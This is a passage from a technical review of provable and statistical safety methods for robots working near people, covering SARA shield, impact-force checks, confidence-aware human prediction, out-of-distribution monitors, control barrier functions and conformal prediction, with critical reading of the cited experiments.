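Next, the shield calculates where the person and the robot could be at every moment until that stop. It encloses each body part and each robot link in a capsule, the shape that a ball sweeps out as it moves along a straight line. A forearm fits into a capsule quite well. In the simplest version of the calculation, a body part's capsule grows with time like this:

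$$r(t) = r_0 + \delta + v_{\max}\,(t + \Delta t)$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting radius, $\delta$ the largest measurement error, $v_{\max}$ the person's top speed and $\Delta t$ the delay of the sensors. The robot's capsules follow its planned path, with an allowance for imperfect tracking. In general nobody can calculate a reachable set exactly, so the capsules are deliberately too big. If a forearm's capsule and a robot link's capsule do not overlap, the forearm and the link cannot touch. A computer can check for overlap very quickly by comparing the distance between the two centre lines with the sum of the radii.

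The shield compares every human body part with every robot link over each short interval of the plan. In an earlier version by Thumm and Althoff, a plan passed only if none of these capsules overlapped. If the plan passes, the robot carries out the one intended step, and the shield repeats the process for the next. Otherwise, the robot discards the plan and follows the failsafe trajectory from the last plan that passed.

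The guarantee holds at every step, by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that later it has a verified way to stop. If the next plan passes the check, it contains a new verified stop. If the plan fails, the robot uses the stop it already has, which is still valid because the shield checked it against every movement the person could make before the robot came to rest. Either way, the robot has a verified stop one step later, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The shield never has to check further ahead than the time the robot needs to stop.

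### Allowing gentle contact

A robot that has to stop before every possible contact spends much of its time stopped when a person works at the same table. SARA shield therefore lets capsules overlap when the contact would be gentle enough. Its contact limits depend on whether the person could recoil, so it first checks whether the robot could trap them.

A body part can be trapped between the robot and a fixed object, such as a table, or between two links of the robot. The shield rules out trapping against an object if the body part cannot reach the object in time, or if the gap between robot and object stays wider than the body part. Thumm and colleagues set the body part's width at the 95th percentile of adult measurements and assume that someone tells the system if an unusually large person is working nearby. This width is conservative for children, whose limbs are thinner.

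The shield also rules out trapping if every point of the link is moving away from the object. Checking only the nearest point is not enough, because a link's near end can swing away from a table while its far end comes down on a hand. If two body parts could be caught together, such as both hands under the gripper, the shield treats them as a single part with their combined width.

It then calculates how much kinetic energy the robot could bring to the contact. For a contact with link $i$, this is

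$$T_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\dot{q}^{\top} E_i\, B(q)\, E_i\,\dot{q}$$

where $\dot{q}$ lists the joint speeds, $B(q)$ describes how the arm's mass is distributed in its current posture, and $E_i$ removes the joints beyond link $i$, whose rotation does not move the point of contact. A plan passes if, for every link and body part, contact is impossible or the energy is below the limit for that type of contact.

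The limits for blunt surfaces come from ISO. They are 0.49 joules for a hand, 1.6 for a chest and 0.11 for a face, whether or not the person is trapped. For sharp tools, the limit is much lower when the person is trapped. An edge may hit a free hand with up to 0.375 joules, but a trapped hand with only 0.02.

Some of these limits are less cautious than they look. The limit for a wedge hitting a free hand is 2.0 joules, four times the limit for a blunt surface. The wedge limit comes from experiments that looked for skin damage, while the blunt limits are meant to prevent pain, so a blow from a wedge could stay within the limit and still hurt. The face limit of 0.11 joules converts to about 128 newtons using ISO's stiffness for the face, roughly twice ISO's force limit of 65 newtons.

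### What did the experiments find?

To measure how much work a robot gets done under the shield, Thumm and colleagues recorded six adults doing five tasks beside a stationary robot arm. The participants stacked blocks, built a tower, solved a puzzle, drove in screws and assembled robot modules, for three minutes each. The researchers then simulated the arm moving back and forth between two points on the same table under several safety methods, and compared how much of its path it completed with what it would complete at full speed with no protection.

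| Safety method | Path completed with a blunt tool (%) | Provably safe under the researchers' assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8 | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5 | No |
| Stop at the latest possible moment | 59.2 | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5 | No |
| Limit speed according to reflected mass | 83.4 | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3 | Yes |
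| SARA shield | 92.6 | Yes |

The fixed 1.17-metre zone hardly let the robot move. Checking reachable sets and stopping at the last moment let it complete more than half of its path, and allowing gentle contact let it complete most of the rest. The improvement from 82.3 to 92.6 per cent is puzzling because it should come from distinguishing free contact from trapping, but the listed limits for a blunt tool are the same in both cases. With sharp tools, where the limits do differ, the robot completed 92.5 per cent of its path using SARA shield.

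The people in these recordings were not reacting to a moving robot, so the researchers also ran the real arm beside a person doing the tasks. SARA shield completed 93.7 per cent of the path, compared with 55.9 per cent for the method that always avoids contact.

The researchers tested safety separately. For trapped contact, the arm pressed blunt, wedge-shaped, edged and sheet-like tools into a certified measuring device, which they set up to imitate five parts of the body. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. For free contact, the arm hit a pendulum, and they calculated the transferred energy from how high the pendulum swung. The energy stayed below the chosen limit in all 145 collisions.

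The pendulum test is weaker than this perfect record suggests. In an elastic collision, the arm passes on all its energy only if the pendulum's mass equals the arm's reflected mass, which was 4.3 kilograms. The team used pendulums on both sides of that value, from 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms, but at higher speeds they measured much less energy than the shield allowed and suspected that the collisions were not elastic. If the pendulum absorbed only part of the arm's energy, the arm could have exceeded the limit without the test detecting it. In both tests, the researchers also gave the shield the position of the imaginary body part, so the results do not show how well it works when its sensors lose track of somebody.

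### Checking force directly

Energy only roughly indicates what a person feels. Liu and Althoff (2021), in *Online Verification of Impact-Force-Limiting Control for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, checked the predicted force instead. Their robot may carry out a plan if, at every moment, it is standing still, cannot touch the person, or cannot exceed the force limits. As in SARA shield, every plan ends in a verified stop.

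The model used to predict the force treats the hand as a small mass behind a spring and a damper, and the robot as a heavier mass with its own spring and damper. A second version holds the hand fixed, as if it lay on a table. The program then calculates the largest force that could occur for any collision time, any robot speed in the plan and, if the hand is free, any hand speed up to 2 metres per second.

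The model's constants came from 43 collisions with a free hand and 41 with a trapped one. The researchers chose the smallest range of uncertainty that contained every measured force curve. For free contact, this range includes an error of about 80 newtons in either direction, a large share of the 220 newtons they allowed for a brief impact. For safety reasons, all the collisions involved the first author's hand. A child's hand or one with stiff muscles could produce forces outside the range, and the calculation would not detect this.

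In the demonstration, the force limits were 220 newtons for the initial impact and 140 newtons for sustained pressure. When a motion-capture system tracked the hand, the robot ran at full speed even with the hand less than a metre away, and slowed only when the hand was in its path. Without tracking, the robot had to allow for a collision at any time, so it moved slowly throughout. The measured forces never exceeded the predicted maximum.

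The method covers only a blunt tool touching a hand that stays passive after the impact. Thumm and colleagues object that it needs new collision tests on people for every robot and body part, and a wide range of participants. Repeating 84 collisions on a person's face would be hard to justify, so energy limits are probably more practical for most of the body.

### Putting a shield around a learned controller

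Neither check depends on how the robot chose its movement. The program that proposes movements can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the shield checks every proposal the same way and replaces any it cannot verify. Thumm and Althoff built their original shield for robots that learn by trial and error, and SARA shield extends it. A badly trained network can make the robot useless, but a working shield should still keep it from becoming dangerous.

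Factories are starting to use learned controllers near people, though with simpler protection. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a two-armed robot that soldered cables into electric motors at a factory run by their employer, the South Korean company Neuromeka. Neural networks controlled the delicate steps, and conventional programs controlled the rest. The robot worked without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors.

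To detect people, another neural network used laser scanner data to estimate, ten times a second, which parts of the space around the robot were occupied. The robot slowed to 70 per cent of its normal speed if anything entered an outer zone and stopped if anything entered an inner one. The network was trained with boxes of random size and motion instead of workers, so it did not learn that obstacles have a standard human shape or gait. This could help people who move atypically. But nobody has proved a limit on how often the network misses something, and Kim and colleagues call it a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

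Kim and colleagues compared the robot's recorded movements with SARA shield's energy limits afterwards, rather than running SARA shield in the factory. In the slow-down zone, the faster arm peaked at 0.295 joules, which is below the blunt-contact limits for the hand, arms and chest but 2.7 times the limit for the face. They considered contact with the face unlikely because the arms' tools work between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor. To meet the face limit as well, the robot would have to slow to about 43 per cent of its normal speed instead of 70 per cent.

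The height argument is reasonable for adults standing upright, but it fails for a worwho bends down to pick up a dropped part and would fail for a typical five-year-old, whose face is within that band. The comparison also treats every contact as blunt, although one of the arms carries a soldering iron. For an edge against trapped skin, Thumm and colleagues allow 0.02 joules, about a fifteenth of the measured peak, and no energy limit accounts for the heat of the iron's tip.

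### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee depends on the person moving no faster than the assumed maximum speed. SARA shield assumes that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second, although ISO 13855 uses 2.0 for hands at short distances. The hand speeds marked on Liu and Althoff's plots range from 1.72 to 1.92 metres per second. At 1.92 metres per second, a hand gets 13 centimetres beyond its calculated reachable set in 0.4 seconds.

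The sensors and the robot must also perform as assumed. Thumm and colleagues used a laboratory motion-capture system with a known maximum error. If a toddler is hidden behind a sofa, the system has no capsule for them, and the shield will approve a plan that goes through them. The robot must follow its planned path within a known error and brake as quickly as it did when new. ISO 13855 recommends regular checks or monitoring where stopping times can increase with age.

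Even a perfect stop does not rule out injury, because people can run into a stationary robot or fall onto it. Thumm and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody actively moves into a hurtful contact, which is a big exception for a method meant to handle arbitrary movement. An arm with a reflected mass of 4.3 kilograms reaches the 0.49-joule hand limit at 0.48 metres per second. If a 0.6-kilogram hand swings at 1.6 metres per second into an arm moving at that speed, the spring model from the previous section gives a compression energy of 1.14 joules, more than twice the limit. If the arm is stationary, the energy is 0.67 joules, which is still above the limit.

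The usual argument for stopping, that a stationary robot is no more dangerous than a table, is fair for a padded arm with no tool. A robot holding a screwdriver at chest height can still injure someone who moves into it. Designers can reduce this risk by having the robot turn sharp tools away from people before it stops.

Some engineers find worst-case planning too cautious, because most people near a robot never lunge at it and every unnecessary stop slows production. Kim and colleagues replayed recordings of workers around their robot and estimated that stopping whenever anything came within 20 centimetres of the table would add 23 per cent to production time. The estimate fell to 9 per cent with their neural network's zones, and to 11 per cent when they replaced the fixed stop zone with distances that varied with the robot's speed, according to the separation formula. Much of the added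 time therefore seems to come from crude zones and sensing rather than from the formula itself.

Allowing gentle contact goes further, as the rise from 59 to 93 per cent in Thumm and colleagues' simulation shows. Another option is to replace the fixed speed limit with a statistical one, as a conformal version of SARA shield does. Gentle contact keeps the guarantee about where people can move, but it requires energy limits that suit the person being touched, and nobody has measured these for children. A nursery robot would therefore have to keep its distance, and its designers would have to assume a generous running speed for the children. If a child runs at 3 metres per second, the robot in the first example needs 1.45 metres plus margins to move at full speed. Even when moving very slowly, it has to stop when a child is 30 centimetres away, so it could not hand a child a toy, though it could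 tidy the far side of a room.

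## How can a robot notice that a person is not moving as expected?

Worst-case planning suits a robot that can stop quickly, because the area a person could get to grows fast. After three seconds at 1.6 metres per second, a person could be anywhere within 4.8 metres of where they started. A robot crossing a room has to plan several seconds ahead, and if it avoided everywhere people could get to in that time, it would often find no route.

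Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, measured how often a safety monitor designed for the worst case interrupts a robot car in simulated driving. The car tried to merge into a roundabout, and the monitor took over from its planner whenever another driver could cause a crash by taking the worst possible action. Even when that driver cooperated just as the planner expected, the monitor took over in 23 per cent of time steps.

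Predictions let a robot disregard movements that people rarely make, so it needs a way to detect when a person is making one.

### A model of people heading for a goal

Many prediction methods use the noisily rational model, which comes from economics and cognitive science. It assumes that people usually choose actions that serve their goals, but not always:

$$P(u \mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

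Here $x$ is the person's state, such as their position, and $u$ is an action, such as a step to the left. $Q(x,u)$ scores how well that action serves the assumed goal. The sum over every available action $u'$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The non-negative number $\beta$ sets how strongly the score influences the choice.

Suppose a person is 5 metres from a door and can take a one-metre step forwards, left, right or backwards. A simple $Q$ is minus the total distance they walk to reach the door, including this step. That distance is 5 metres if they step forwards, 6.1 if they step sideways and 7 if they step backwards. With $\beta = 10$, the model gives the forward step a probability of more than 99.99 per cent. With $\beta = 1$, the probability is 56 per cent, and with $\beta = 0.05$, all four steps are about equally likely.

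### Losing confidence in the model

Researchers traditionally call $\beta$ the rationality coefficient. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed treating it instead as the robot's confidence in its model. Somebody who walks around a coffee spill that the robot can't see is acting rationally, but the robot's model explains their path badly.

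In confidence-aware prediction, the robot keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of several values of $\beta$, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every observed step:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x;\beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x;\beta')\, b(\beta')}$$

Suppose the robot considers only two models, a confident one with a high $\beta$ and an unconfident one with a low $\beta$, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The person then takes a step to which the confident model gave a probability of 0.02 and the unconfident model 0.20. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.01 and 0.10, so the unconfident model's new probability is 0.10/0.11, or about 91 per cent. A second step with the same probabilities raises this to about 99 per cent.

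The robot averages its forecasts over the values of $\beta$, weighted by these probabilities. While the person heads straight for the door, the combined forecast is a narrow band in that direction. When they turn away from the door, the forecast spreads out and the planner leaves them more room.

A long spell of predictable behaviour makes the robot slower to react. If it begins 99 per cent sure of the confident model, it needs three of these surprising steps instead of one to reach 91 per cent belief in the other. Fisac and colleagues limit this effect by letting the probabilities drift back towards equality between observations, so old evidence gradually counts for less.

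The tests used 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated quadcopter flying through the same space. They compared the adaptive robot with two robots whose $\beta$ stayed fixed at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three robots did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the adaptive robot usually kept further away from them and still arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal that the robot did not know about, all three robots kept similar distances from them, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster. The people in the recordings were not reacting to the simulated quadcopter, so the tests do not show how people and robot influence each other.

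The robot with $\beta = 0.05$ got closer to people in the coffee test, even though it should have been the most cautious. This may be because a low $\beta$ describes somebody who picks a new direction at random for every step. After ten one-metre steps, such a person is typically only about 3 metres from where they started, whereas somebody walking straight has gone 10 metres. A robot with no confidence in its model can therefore still underestimate how far a person will get.

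*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) offers a compromise between a probabilistic forecast and a full reachable set. The robot discards any human action whose predicted probability is below a threshold, treats the rest as equally possible, and calculates everywhere the person could get to by taking them. In one test, the robot's model assumed the person was heading for one of two goals, but the person walked straight between them. The probabilistic forecast gave too little probability to the space between the goals, which led to a collision. The compromise method kept that space in its forecast, and the robot avoided the person while blocking off much less of the room than a full reachable set would have.

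The early systems could handle only one or two people, and their robots moved slowly because the predictions took so long to compute. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that removes much of this limit. It simulates 8,192 possible futures for a person in parallel on a graphics processor in about 8 milliseconds. A wheeled robot using it moved at up to 1.1 metres per second in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, and in one experiment it shared the room with five people.

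With several people present, the forecasts of their movement covered most of the free floor, and the robot became too cautious. The researchers then assumed that anyone standing still on camera would not move fast. This got the robot moving again, but the forecasts no longer allowed for a sudden start, the movement the robot would be least prepared for. When one of the planners found no collision-free path, it kept the previous path, whereas SARA shield would have switched to a verified stop. Lu and colleagues report near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and a poor fit between the model and the people.

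### Detecting unfamiliar data

Confidence-aware prediction detects a problem only after the person has done something improbable. Out-of-distribution detection can sometimes warn the robot earlier by checking whether its sensor data resemble the data used to train or calibrate its model. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes between inputs that fall outside the conditions a system was designed for and inputs that fall within those conditions but that its model never learned properly. A toddler in a factory would be an example of the first, and a factory worker with a tremor would be an example of the second. The robot should probably stop in both cases. Afterwards, the engineers need to keep toddlers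 out of the factory in the first case and retrain the model to handle the worker's tremor in the second.

Unfamiliar data can be harmless. A worker in a carnival costume, for example, may set off the alarm while moving normally. Missing a dangerous movement is a worse error, and it can happen when someone who looks like the people in the training images suddenly lunges, because each image is familiar and only the movement is strange.

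Some detectors therefore monitor the forecast's errors over time. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) applies this approach to software that predicts the paths of nearby cars. They say this software often fails without warning, because its forecasts still look plausible and its stated uncertainty does not rise. When they shifted recorded paths by about half a metre on average, the mean forecast error rose from 1.17 to 2.89 metres.

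Their detector compares each block of recent errors with the normal pattern and adds up the differences:

$$W_k = \max\{0,\; W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta\}$$

$D_k$ measures how far block $k$ differs from normal, and $\zeta$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The system triggers an alarm when the running total $W_k$ exceeds a threshold. Raising that threshold makes false alarms exponentially rarer, while the guaranteed limit on the delay grows only in proportion to the threshold. But each block contained 50 errors, which would take 1.7 seconds to collect at 30 readings per second. The system also can't calculate a forecast's error until it has seen what happened.

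When Guo and Su set their detector to catch 95 per cent of altered scenes, it also flagged 24 per cent of normal scenes on motorways and 39 per cent in dense city traffic. The best older method flagged 36 and 51 per cent respectively. If one moment in a thousand were truly abnormal, even the lower motorway rate would produce about 250 false alarms for every real one. False alarms can also compound. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) calculates that if each forecast needed 50 valid camera frames, rejecting 5 per cent of frames would block 92.3 per cent of forecasts.

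### What should an alarm trigger?

The mildest response is to slow down or keep a wider margin, which disrupts the work little if the alarm is false. Stopping is more disruptive, and a robot that stops several times a minute is of little use. Handing control to a person helps with problems the robot cannot resolve, such as what to do about someone lying on the floor. However, that person needs time to understand the situation, so if somebody is already within arm's reach, the robot should stop before asking for help.

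A flying drone cannot simply stop when an alarm sounds. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that instead plans a safe route to one of the fallback places on a list it keeps, such as empty flat roofs for a drone or vacant road shoulders for a car.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that detecting a problem is "diagnostic evidence, not protection evidence" if no timely response is available. It asks researchers to report failed handovers and unnecessary interventions as well as missed detections. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated alarms together with the interventions they trigger, across 1,562 episodes of robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. Some monitors that scored well on conventional measures did more harm than good once the evaluation accounted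 for false alarms, timing and the downsides of intervening. Those monitors predict robot failures rather than unexpected human behaviour, but the same downsides apply when a robot stops for a child who is only flapping their hands.

### Changing the robot's command as little as possible

Control barrier functions let a robot respond gradually instead of switching between normal movement and a stop. A barrier function $h(x)$ is positive when the robot and person are safely apart, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. The controller keeps to this inequality:

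$$\dot h(x,u_R) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $u_R$ is the robot's command, $x$ now describes both robot and person, and $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero when $h$ is zero and increases with $h$. The inequality allows $h$ to fall quickly far from the edge but prevents it from falling at the edge, so a robot that starts in the safe region stays there.

At every control step, an optimiser looks for the permitted command closest to the one that the robot's normal controller requested, $u_{\text{nom}}$:

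$$u_R^* = \arg\min_{u_R}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u_R-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u_R) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Suppose the minimum gap is 0.3 metres, the actual gap is 0.5 metres, and $\alpha(h) = 2h$ per second. Then $h$ is 0.2 metres, and the gap may shrink by at most 0.4 metres per second. If the hand is still and the normal controller commands an approach at 0.6 metres per second, the optimiser reduces this to 0.4. If the hand approaches at 1 metre per second, the robot must retreat at 0.6 or faster. If it can't, no command satisfies the inequality and the minimum gap is no longer guaranteed.

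### Adding an uncertain forecast

Basic barrier functions often use only the hand's current position, so the robot reacts late. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, added a neural network that forecasts where a hand will be over the next second and how uncertain each position is. The minimum gap widens with the uncertainty:

$$h = d - (d_{\min} + \bar\sigma)$$

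Here $d$ is the distance between the hand and the robot, $d_{\min}$ is the basic minimum gap and $\bar\sigma$ is the extra margin. (Busellato and colleagues write $h$ with the opposite sign.) The robot applies the rule to the hand's current and forecast positions.

The network was trained on more than 33,000 one-second recordings of hand movements. Its forecasts were off by 7.3 centimetres on average after one second, compared with 18.9 centimetres for simple linear extrapolation. Its uncertainty estimates were mostly good, with 90.7 per cent of true positions inside its 90 per cent intervals. Its 99 per cent intervals contained 97.6 per cent, so positions fell outside them more than twice as often as they should have. Unexpected movements are especially likely to be among those misses.

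In the first experiment, a second robot moved a wooden hand upwards at up to 1 metre per second into the path of a robot arm, with five runs per method. In the second, a human operator imitated those movements while the arm delivered an object to the operator's other hand, with three runs per method. The researchers counted a violation when the arm came more than 10 millimetres inside the safety boundary, so a violation did not necessarily mean contact.

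| Barrier function based on | Violations per run, wooden hand | Violations per run, operator | Mean depth of violation, operator (cm) | Time to finish, operator (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current hand position | 43.0 | 94.3 | 2.3 | 5.84 |
| Forecast without uncertainty | 13.3 | 34.3 | 3.6 | 5.65 |
| Forecast with uncertainty | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 5.34 |

The improvement is large, and it did not make the robot slower. The margin seems to matter most, because when the researchers set its weight to zero but kept the rest of their method, violations with the wooden hand rose from 0.2 to 7.0 per run.

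The comparison probably makes the plain barrier function look worse than it should. All versions used $\alpha(h) = 125h$. At that setting, a robot one centimetre outside the boundary is still allowed to approach at 1.25 metres per second, so the plain version hardly brakes until it is very close to the boundary. A smaller factor might have prevented many of its violations.

The experiments also tested fast movement more than unexpected movement, since the wooden hand repeated the same stroke and the operator copied it. There was only one operator, and the reported average and spread for the new method are consistent with two runs without violations and one with six. The method also does not give a strict guarantee. The optimiser may break the distance rule in return for a penalty, so that it always finds some command. The extra margin can never exceed $d_{\min}$, so the required gap at most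 doubles, however uncertain the forecast becomes.

### A lunge may be over too soon

Suppose a hand is 40 centimetres from a robot arm and lunges towards it at 2 metres per second. The hand arrives in 0.2 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second takes six images. If the robot starts with a 99 per cent probability that its model is correct, it needs three surprising observations, or 0.1 seconds, to raise the probability that the model is failing to 91 per cent. That leaves 0.1 seconds, but the arm in the previous section needed 0.3 seconds to stop. Detection could also take longer, because the first images of a lunge may look just like an ordinary reach.

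Updating the robot's confidence in its model is much more useful when the surprise develops over seconds. In a traffic scene from *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), a car entered a junction out of turn while the cars around it stayed put. A learned model predicted that it would stay put too. A robot car approaching at 21 metres per second detected the danger 47.8 metres, or about 2.3 seconds, before the stop line when it tracked its confidence in the model. Without tracking, it detected the danger 5.83 metres, or 0.28 seconds, before the line and crashed despite braking as hard as it could.

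Designers usually handle the lunge by putting a worst-case layer, such as the safety shield in the previous section, underneath the predictions. The planner then uses the predictions only to choose paths on which the shield seldom has to intervene. A bad prediction delays the robot but does not remove the safety guarantee, as long as the shield's assumptions hold.

After their near misses, Lu and colleagues recommend adding such methods, including FaSTrack, which Fisac and colleagues already used. FaSTrack limits how far a robot can stray from its planned path, but the robot would also need a bound on how far a person can stray from the forecast.

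Tian and colleagues tested a related monitor that protects only against actions that are likely enough under a model of the other driver, and returns to the full worst case as confidence in that model falls. With cooperative drivers at the roundabout, it took over in 4.7 per cent of time steps, compared with 23.3 per cent for the full worst-case monitor. With a distracted driver who ignored the robot, it took over about as often as the full worst-case monitor, and none of the 20 encounters ended in a collision. A version that never updated its confidence collided in 25 per cent of encounters. However, unlike a worst-case layer that is always on, the monitor has to detect the problem before it widens its protection, so somebody who behaves predictably for a minute and then lunges may do so when the protection is narrowest.

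### People who always move differently

A worst-case layer does not help somebody whose normal movement is improbable under the robot's model. If a child walks in loops or a person's tremor makes each reach look erratic, the robot's confidence may stay low for as long as they are nearby. It would keep its distance, move slowly and perhaps never finish handing them anything. This may be safe, but it gives the worst service to the people assistive robots are often meant to help.

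Bansal and colleagues calculated how long a robot could take to regain confidence that a person was walking straight. The robot began by assigning a 90 per cent probability to the person moving at random, and had to reach a 90 per cent probability that they were walking straight. This took 3.2 seconds if the person walked perfectly straight and 11.2 seconds if they kept veering by 15 degrees. If a person veers further, the robot may never reach 90 per cent, however regular their path is.

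A better model of human behaviour can solve this problem, but more caution can't. In another of Tian and colleagues' tests, the drivers cooperated with the robot, but its model assumed that drivers ignore robots. Their cooperation therefore looked irrational, and the monitor took over in 24.7 per cent of time steps, slightly more often than the full worst-case version did. With a model that allowed for cooperation, the figure was 4.7 per cent, even though the drivers were equally predictable in both cases.

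This suggests fitting the model to the individual when a person moves atypically. Fisac and colleagues show how a robot can update its estimate of a person's goal along with its confidence, and their quadcopter also adjusted its estimate of each person's walking speed. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) applies a similar idea when a person and a robot control a machine together. The robot has a set of possible human policies, estimates which best explain the person's recent actions, and chooses its assistance accordingly. A forgetting factor reduces the weight of older evidence, so the estimate can change if the person tires or tries something new.

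A bank like this contains only behaviour that its designers thought of. If none of the policies resembles the person, the robot will still choose the closest one, so it needs to track how well that policy explains what the person does. None of these experiments tested adaptation with autistic children or people who have tremors. Adaptation also cannot replace the worst-case layer, because a robot that has learned a person's usual tremor still cannot predict their first seizure.

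## What do statistical safety guarantees promise about an unusual person?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning any predictor's output into a set that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 99.99 per cent. Engineers who use it accept a small, known risk so that the robot can use some of the space that worst-case planning would keep empty. Like any statistical guarantee, the probability is an average, and it may be far too optimistic for somebody who moves differently from the people the engineers recorded.

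### How conformal prediction works

Engineers can start with any program that forecasts where a hand will be in 0.4 seconds. They run it on recordings they did not use to train it, called calibration examples, and compare each forecast with where the hand went. Each example gets a score, which is higher the worse the forecast was. The simplest score is the error in centimetres.

The engineers then sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick one near the top. With $n$ examples and an allowed miss rate $\epsilon$, they pick the score in position

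$$k = \lceil (1-\epsilon)(n+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and an allowed miss rate of 10 per cent, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12 centimetres, the robot draws a ball with a radius of 12 centimetres around every new forecast and assumes that the hand will be somewhere inside it.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that the ball will contain the hand at least 90 per cent of the time, however bad the forecasting program is. A program that makes larger errors produces larger balls.

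Guaranteeing a lower miss rate requires more examples. If $k$ is larger than $n$, no score on the list is high enough, and the method returns an unlimited set, meaning that the hand could be anywhere. A 90 per cent guarantee needs at least 9 examples, a 99 per cent guarantee 99, and a 99.99 per cent guarantee 9,999. With only the minimum number, the true miss rate depends heavily on which examples happen to be drawn. With 9,999 independent examples, there is a 5 per cent chance that it is more than three times the target.

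### Where the proof needs new people to resemble old ones

The proof is short. Add the new case's score, which nobody knows yet, to the $n$ calibration scores. Now assume that all $n+1$ cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to turn up in any order. The new score is then as likely to be the largest as the smallest or anything in between. The ball contains the hand whenever the new score is no larger than $s_{(k)}$, the score the engineers picked, so

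$$P\left(s_{n+1} \le s_{(k)}\right) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\epsilon$$

The proof relies only on exchangeability, so it needs no top speed and no theory of how people move. If the 99 examples show factory workers and the new person has a tremor that doubles the forecast error, their score is no longer equally likely to have any rank. It will usually be near the top, and the first inequality fails. The ball might then contain their hand 60 per cent of the time or 5 per cent, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

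Exchangeability can fail even for one person, for example if engineers film a worker in the morning and the robot works with the same worker in the afternoon, when they are tired. Counting video frames also overstates the sample size, because successive frames of the same movement are nearly identical. At 25 frames per second, a camera collects 9,999 frames in under seven minutes, but these contain much less information than 9,999 separate movements.

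### From camera images to a verified stop

The most complete attempt to base a robot's safety on this method is *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, published in April 2026 by Thumm, Frei, Ni, Althoff and Pavone. They took SARA shield, which checks the safety of every planned movement, and replaced its model of the human with forecasts made from camera images.

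Their software finds 13 joints of the body in two camera views, estimates how uncertain each position is, and combines the views into a three-dimensional pose. A neural network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and forecasts the next ten, which cover 0.4 seconds. It also forecasts its own uncertainty. The score for each joint is the error divided by that uncertainty:

$$A = \frac{\lVert p - \hat p \rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}}$$

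Here $p$ is the joint's true position, $\hat p$ is the forecast position, and $C$ is a matrix describing the forecast's spread in each direction. The square root of the largest eigenvalue of $C$, $\lambda_{\max}(C)$, is the spread in the direction where it is largest. With a threshold of 6, a joint with a spread of 3 centimetres gets a sphere of radius 18 centimetres, and a half-hidden joint with a spread of 10 centimetres gets a sphere of radius 60 centimetres.

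The researchers set a separate threshold for every joint and time step, each targeting 99.99 per cent. The shield joins the spheres of neighbouring joints into capsules and checks them for overlap as usual, but this version does not allow gentle contact. A single forecast has 130 spheres, so even if every sphere meets its target, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 1.3 per cent.

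Because exchangeability is unlikely to hold in unfamiliar situations, the system also has two monitors, one for camera images and one for sequences of poses. When the first monitor rejects an image, the software replaces the pose from that image with the one it had already forecast for that moment. It accepts new forecasts again after three valid images in a row. Waiting for 50 valid images instead would make its recent poses unusable 16.6 per cent of the time. Reusing forecasts reduced this to 12.6 per cent and raised the average error by only 1.9 per cent.

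The 99.99 per cent guarantee does not cover reused forecasts. Thumm, Frei and colleagues argue that an old forecast probably resembles the calibration data more than a strange image does. That is reasonable for a blurred frame, but less reassuring if the image looks strange because the person has started to lunge, since the old forecast was made before the lunge.

### How rare must a dangerous failure be?

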